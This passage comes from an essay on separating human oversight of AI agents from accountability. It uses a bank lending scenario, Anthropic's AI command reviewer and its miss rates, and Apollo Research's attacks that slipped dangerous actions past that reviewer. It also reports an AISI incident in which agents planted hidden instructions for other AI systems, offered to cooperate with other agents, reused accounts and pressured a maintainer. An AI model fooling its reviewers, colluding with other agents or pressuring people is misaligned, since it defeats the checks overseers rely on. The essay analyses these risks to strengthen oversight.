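Separating checking from accountability also makes it easier to see whether anyone is doing either job. The bank can measure its reviewers by the faults they catch and the good actions they block. A regulator can ask the manager what she knew and when she acted. If a clerk's approval is supposed to serve both purposes, the bank can excuse a failure at one by saying that the approval is there for the other.

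Hospitals could divide the work in a similar way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes three layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects an AI system's report on one patient, a developer looks for a decline in the system's performance over many patients, and a compliance officer uses patients' reports to require changes. No single person has to spot every kind of failure.

A good argument on the other side is that a reviewer who will have to answer for an error has a reason to look for it, at least when she can find it. An AI reviewer doesn't fear losing its job, and although the manager does, she is several steps away from the decision and may worry more about having the right paperwork than about the baker.

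The power to stop a system can also be too blunt. If the agents are mistreating a few hundred bakers, a manager may hesitate to halt all lending, especially if her employer is profiting. She needs smaller measures, such as sending more cases to people or undoing an update. Someone outside the bank must also be able to question her decision to keep the system running.

Finally, people may not accept having a named executive answer for AI decisions. The American job seekers strongly preferred a human decision at every error rate, and nobody has shown that a named executive would satisfy them instead. They also valued appeals, apparently for reasons beyond catching errors. The executive can't listen to every customer herself, so people should also be able to appeal to someone with the time and power to change the result.

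Separating oversight from accountability makes most sense for large numbers of small, reversible actions. When decisions are few and serious, one person may have time to check each one and answer for it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* relies on the AI reviewer for all of his own coding, but checks each case personally when Claude reviews other teams' code on his behalf. He seems to want a closer check when colleagues will hold him responsible for the result.

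### Answering for work you can't understand

A manager who can't follow what the agents do may seem unable to answer for it. If she repeats the system's explanation, she is no better than the analysts who justified their choices with an AI agent's arguments.

A chief executive can explain how her company checks its accounts even though she can't follow every entry. Baum and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents. They imagine the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. Reading every reply before it goes out would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, so she decides beforehand which messages it may answer, what it must keep confidential and when it has to ask her. Later she inspects its records, including the reasons it gave, and revises the rules.

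Things can go wrong at four points. The overseer's rules may leave something out, the system may translate them badly, the agent may break them, or the overseer may miss the problem when she inspects the records. She is responsible for the first and last of these, while a developer may be more responsible for the other two. Asking which of these failures occurred is more useful to investigators than asking why she didn't read every message.

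It doesn't fully answer the baker, though, because she wants to know why the bank refused her, and a description of its safeguards doesn't include the reason. Someone handling her appeal could test the system by correcting her income and running the application again. If the decision changes, the bank has found a reason it can give her and a mistake it can fix. If no such test gives an understandable answer, the bank shouldn't use the system for decisions that people are entitled to have explained.

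So a manager's lack of understanding is sometimes a reason to stop. *Comprehension Audits* raises a related worry about AI systems that do AI research. It argues that a company can't tell from its technical controls on untrustworthy agents when the risks have become excessive, and proposes adding audits of comprehension. A bank could do something similar by asking its manager to explain randomly selected recent failures to an outside expert. If she regularly can't, the bank should give the agents less to do.

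### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

An AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the system it reviews, particularly if both are versions of one model. The bank's reports would then look excellent even though the reviewer had missed a whole class of errors.

Adding a human doesn't necessarily solve this, as Anthropic's test shows. The AI reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those 116, or about 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands the AI reviewer caught. If human and AI mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands the AI reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people too, so the two checks together caught barely more than the AI reviewer alone.

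Capable agents might also attack AI reviewers or cooperate with them. In the AISI incident, an agent tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. Another left public messages offering to work with agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. None of these agents was reviewing another, but an AI reviewer also reads what an agent writes, so the same tactics could work on it.

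Developers can make reviewers harder to fool. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's reviewer with dangerous actions designed to get past it. The reviewer missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward. Seven percent is still a lot if an agent can keep trying, so Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Several blocked actions should make a user more suspicious than Anthropic's testers were, though the test can't show whether such users would catch more dangerous actions.

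The bank can reduce the risk of shared faults by using AI reviewers from different developers and giving them different information. For example, one could check the agent's code while another compares its loan decisions with customers' payslips. The second reviewer might easily spot a wrong income that the first had missed. Human audits are still necessary, mainly because customers' complaints and a random sample of loans can reveal faults that no AI reviewer was looking for.

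### Approval as a way of staying in control

Some people would want human approval even if AI agents made no mistakes and a firm took responsibility for everything the agents did, because they think people should decide what happens in their own society. The Americans who preferred a car with a manual mode seemed to want this kind of control.

This reason carries more weight when AI systems help to build their successors. Faisal reports that Google DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that such self-improvement had been a major factor in the company's recent progress, but that it would never fully drop human oversight. A company could measure errors and name an executive to answer for them, yet still gradually stop choosing what its systems become. By the time anyone objected, the company might depend on those systems too heavily to go back.

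Humans can end up deciding less and less even when a system is accurate and someone is accountable for it, so separating oversight from accountability doesn't solve this problem. Having a human approve every action doesn't solve it either, because someone who approves whatever appears on the screen isn't exercising control and may feel more in control than they are.

People keep more control by approving fewer but more important decisions. Claude Code users hardly ever refuse a command, but they often reject a plan. A bank could have people decide what its agents are for, which records they may change, and whether to install a more powerful version. These decisions are rare enough for a group to debate them properly.

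Rules set in advance cover only what people foresaw, and AISI's agents did things that their testers hadn't expected. So some individual actions, such as deleting the bank's records or giving an agent new powers, should also wait for a person's approval. The agent in the AISI incident could put pressure on the maintainer, but it couldn't get its code into the project without the maintainer's agreement. Such a check keeps humans in control only if the agent can't bypass it and the person can refuse without being penalized for the delay.
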